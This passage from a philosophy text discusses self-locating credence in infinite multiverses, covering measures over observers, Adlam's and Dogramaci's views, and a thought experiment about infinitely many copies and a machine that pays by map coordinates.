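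Philosophers also disagree about whether there is a correct measure. Adlam, who thinks that rationality doesn't settle such credences, concludes that her view may undermine some reasoning about multiverses. Her conclusion would make it hard to say what counts as evidence for a theory on which everything happens somewhere. The bias towards undeceived observers that Dogramaci and colleagues examine also needs a measure. If a theory has infinitely many ordinary people and infinitely many short-lived brains formed by chance, a measure must give each group a share before the bias can be applied as a multiplier.

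If a man has infinitely many copies and his measure treats them alike, he must, like Morgan with her numbered copies, have a credence of zero that he is any particular one of them. He can still put a coin in his own pocket, but he can no longer benefit from using the machine that pays by map coordinates. Sending £100 to either position was worth £50 to each of the two twins, but sending any finite sum to one position is now worth nothing to him. The machine could reach him only by paying everyone who fits his description, which would take an infinite amount of money.
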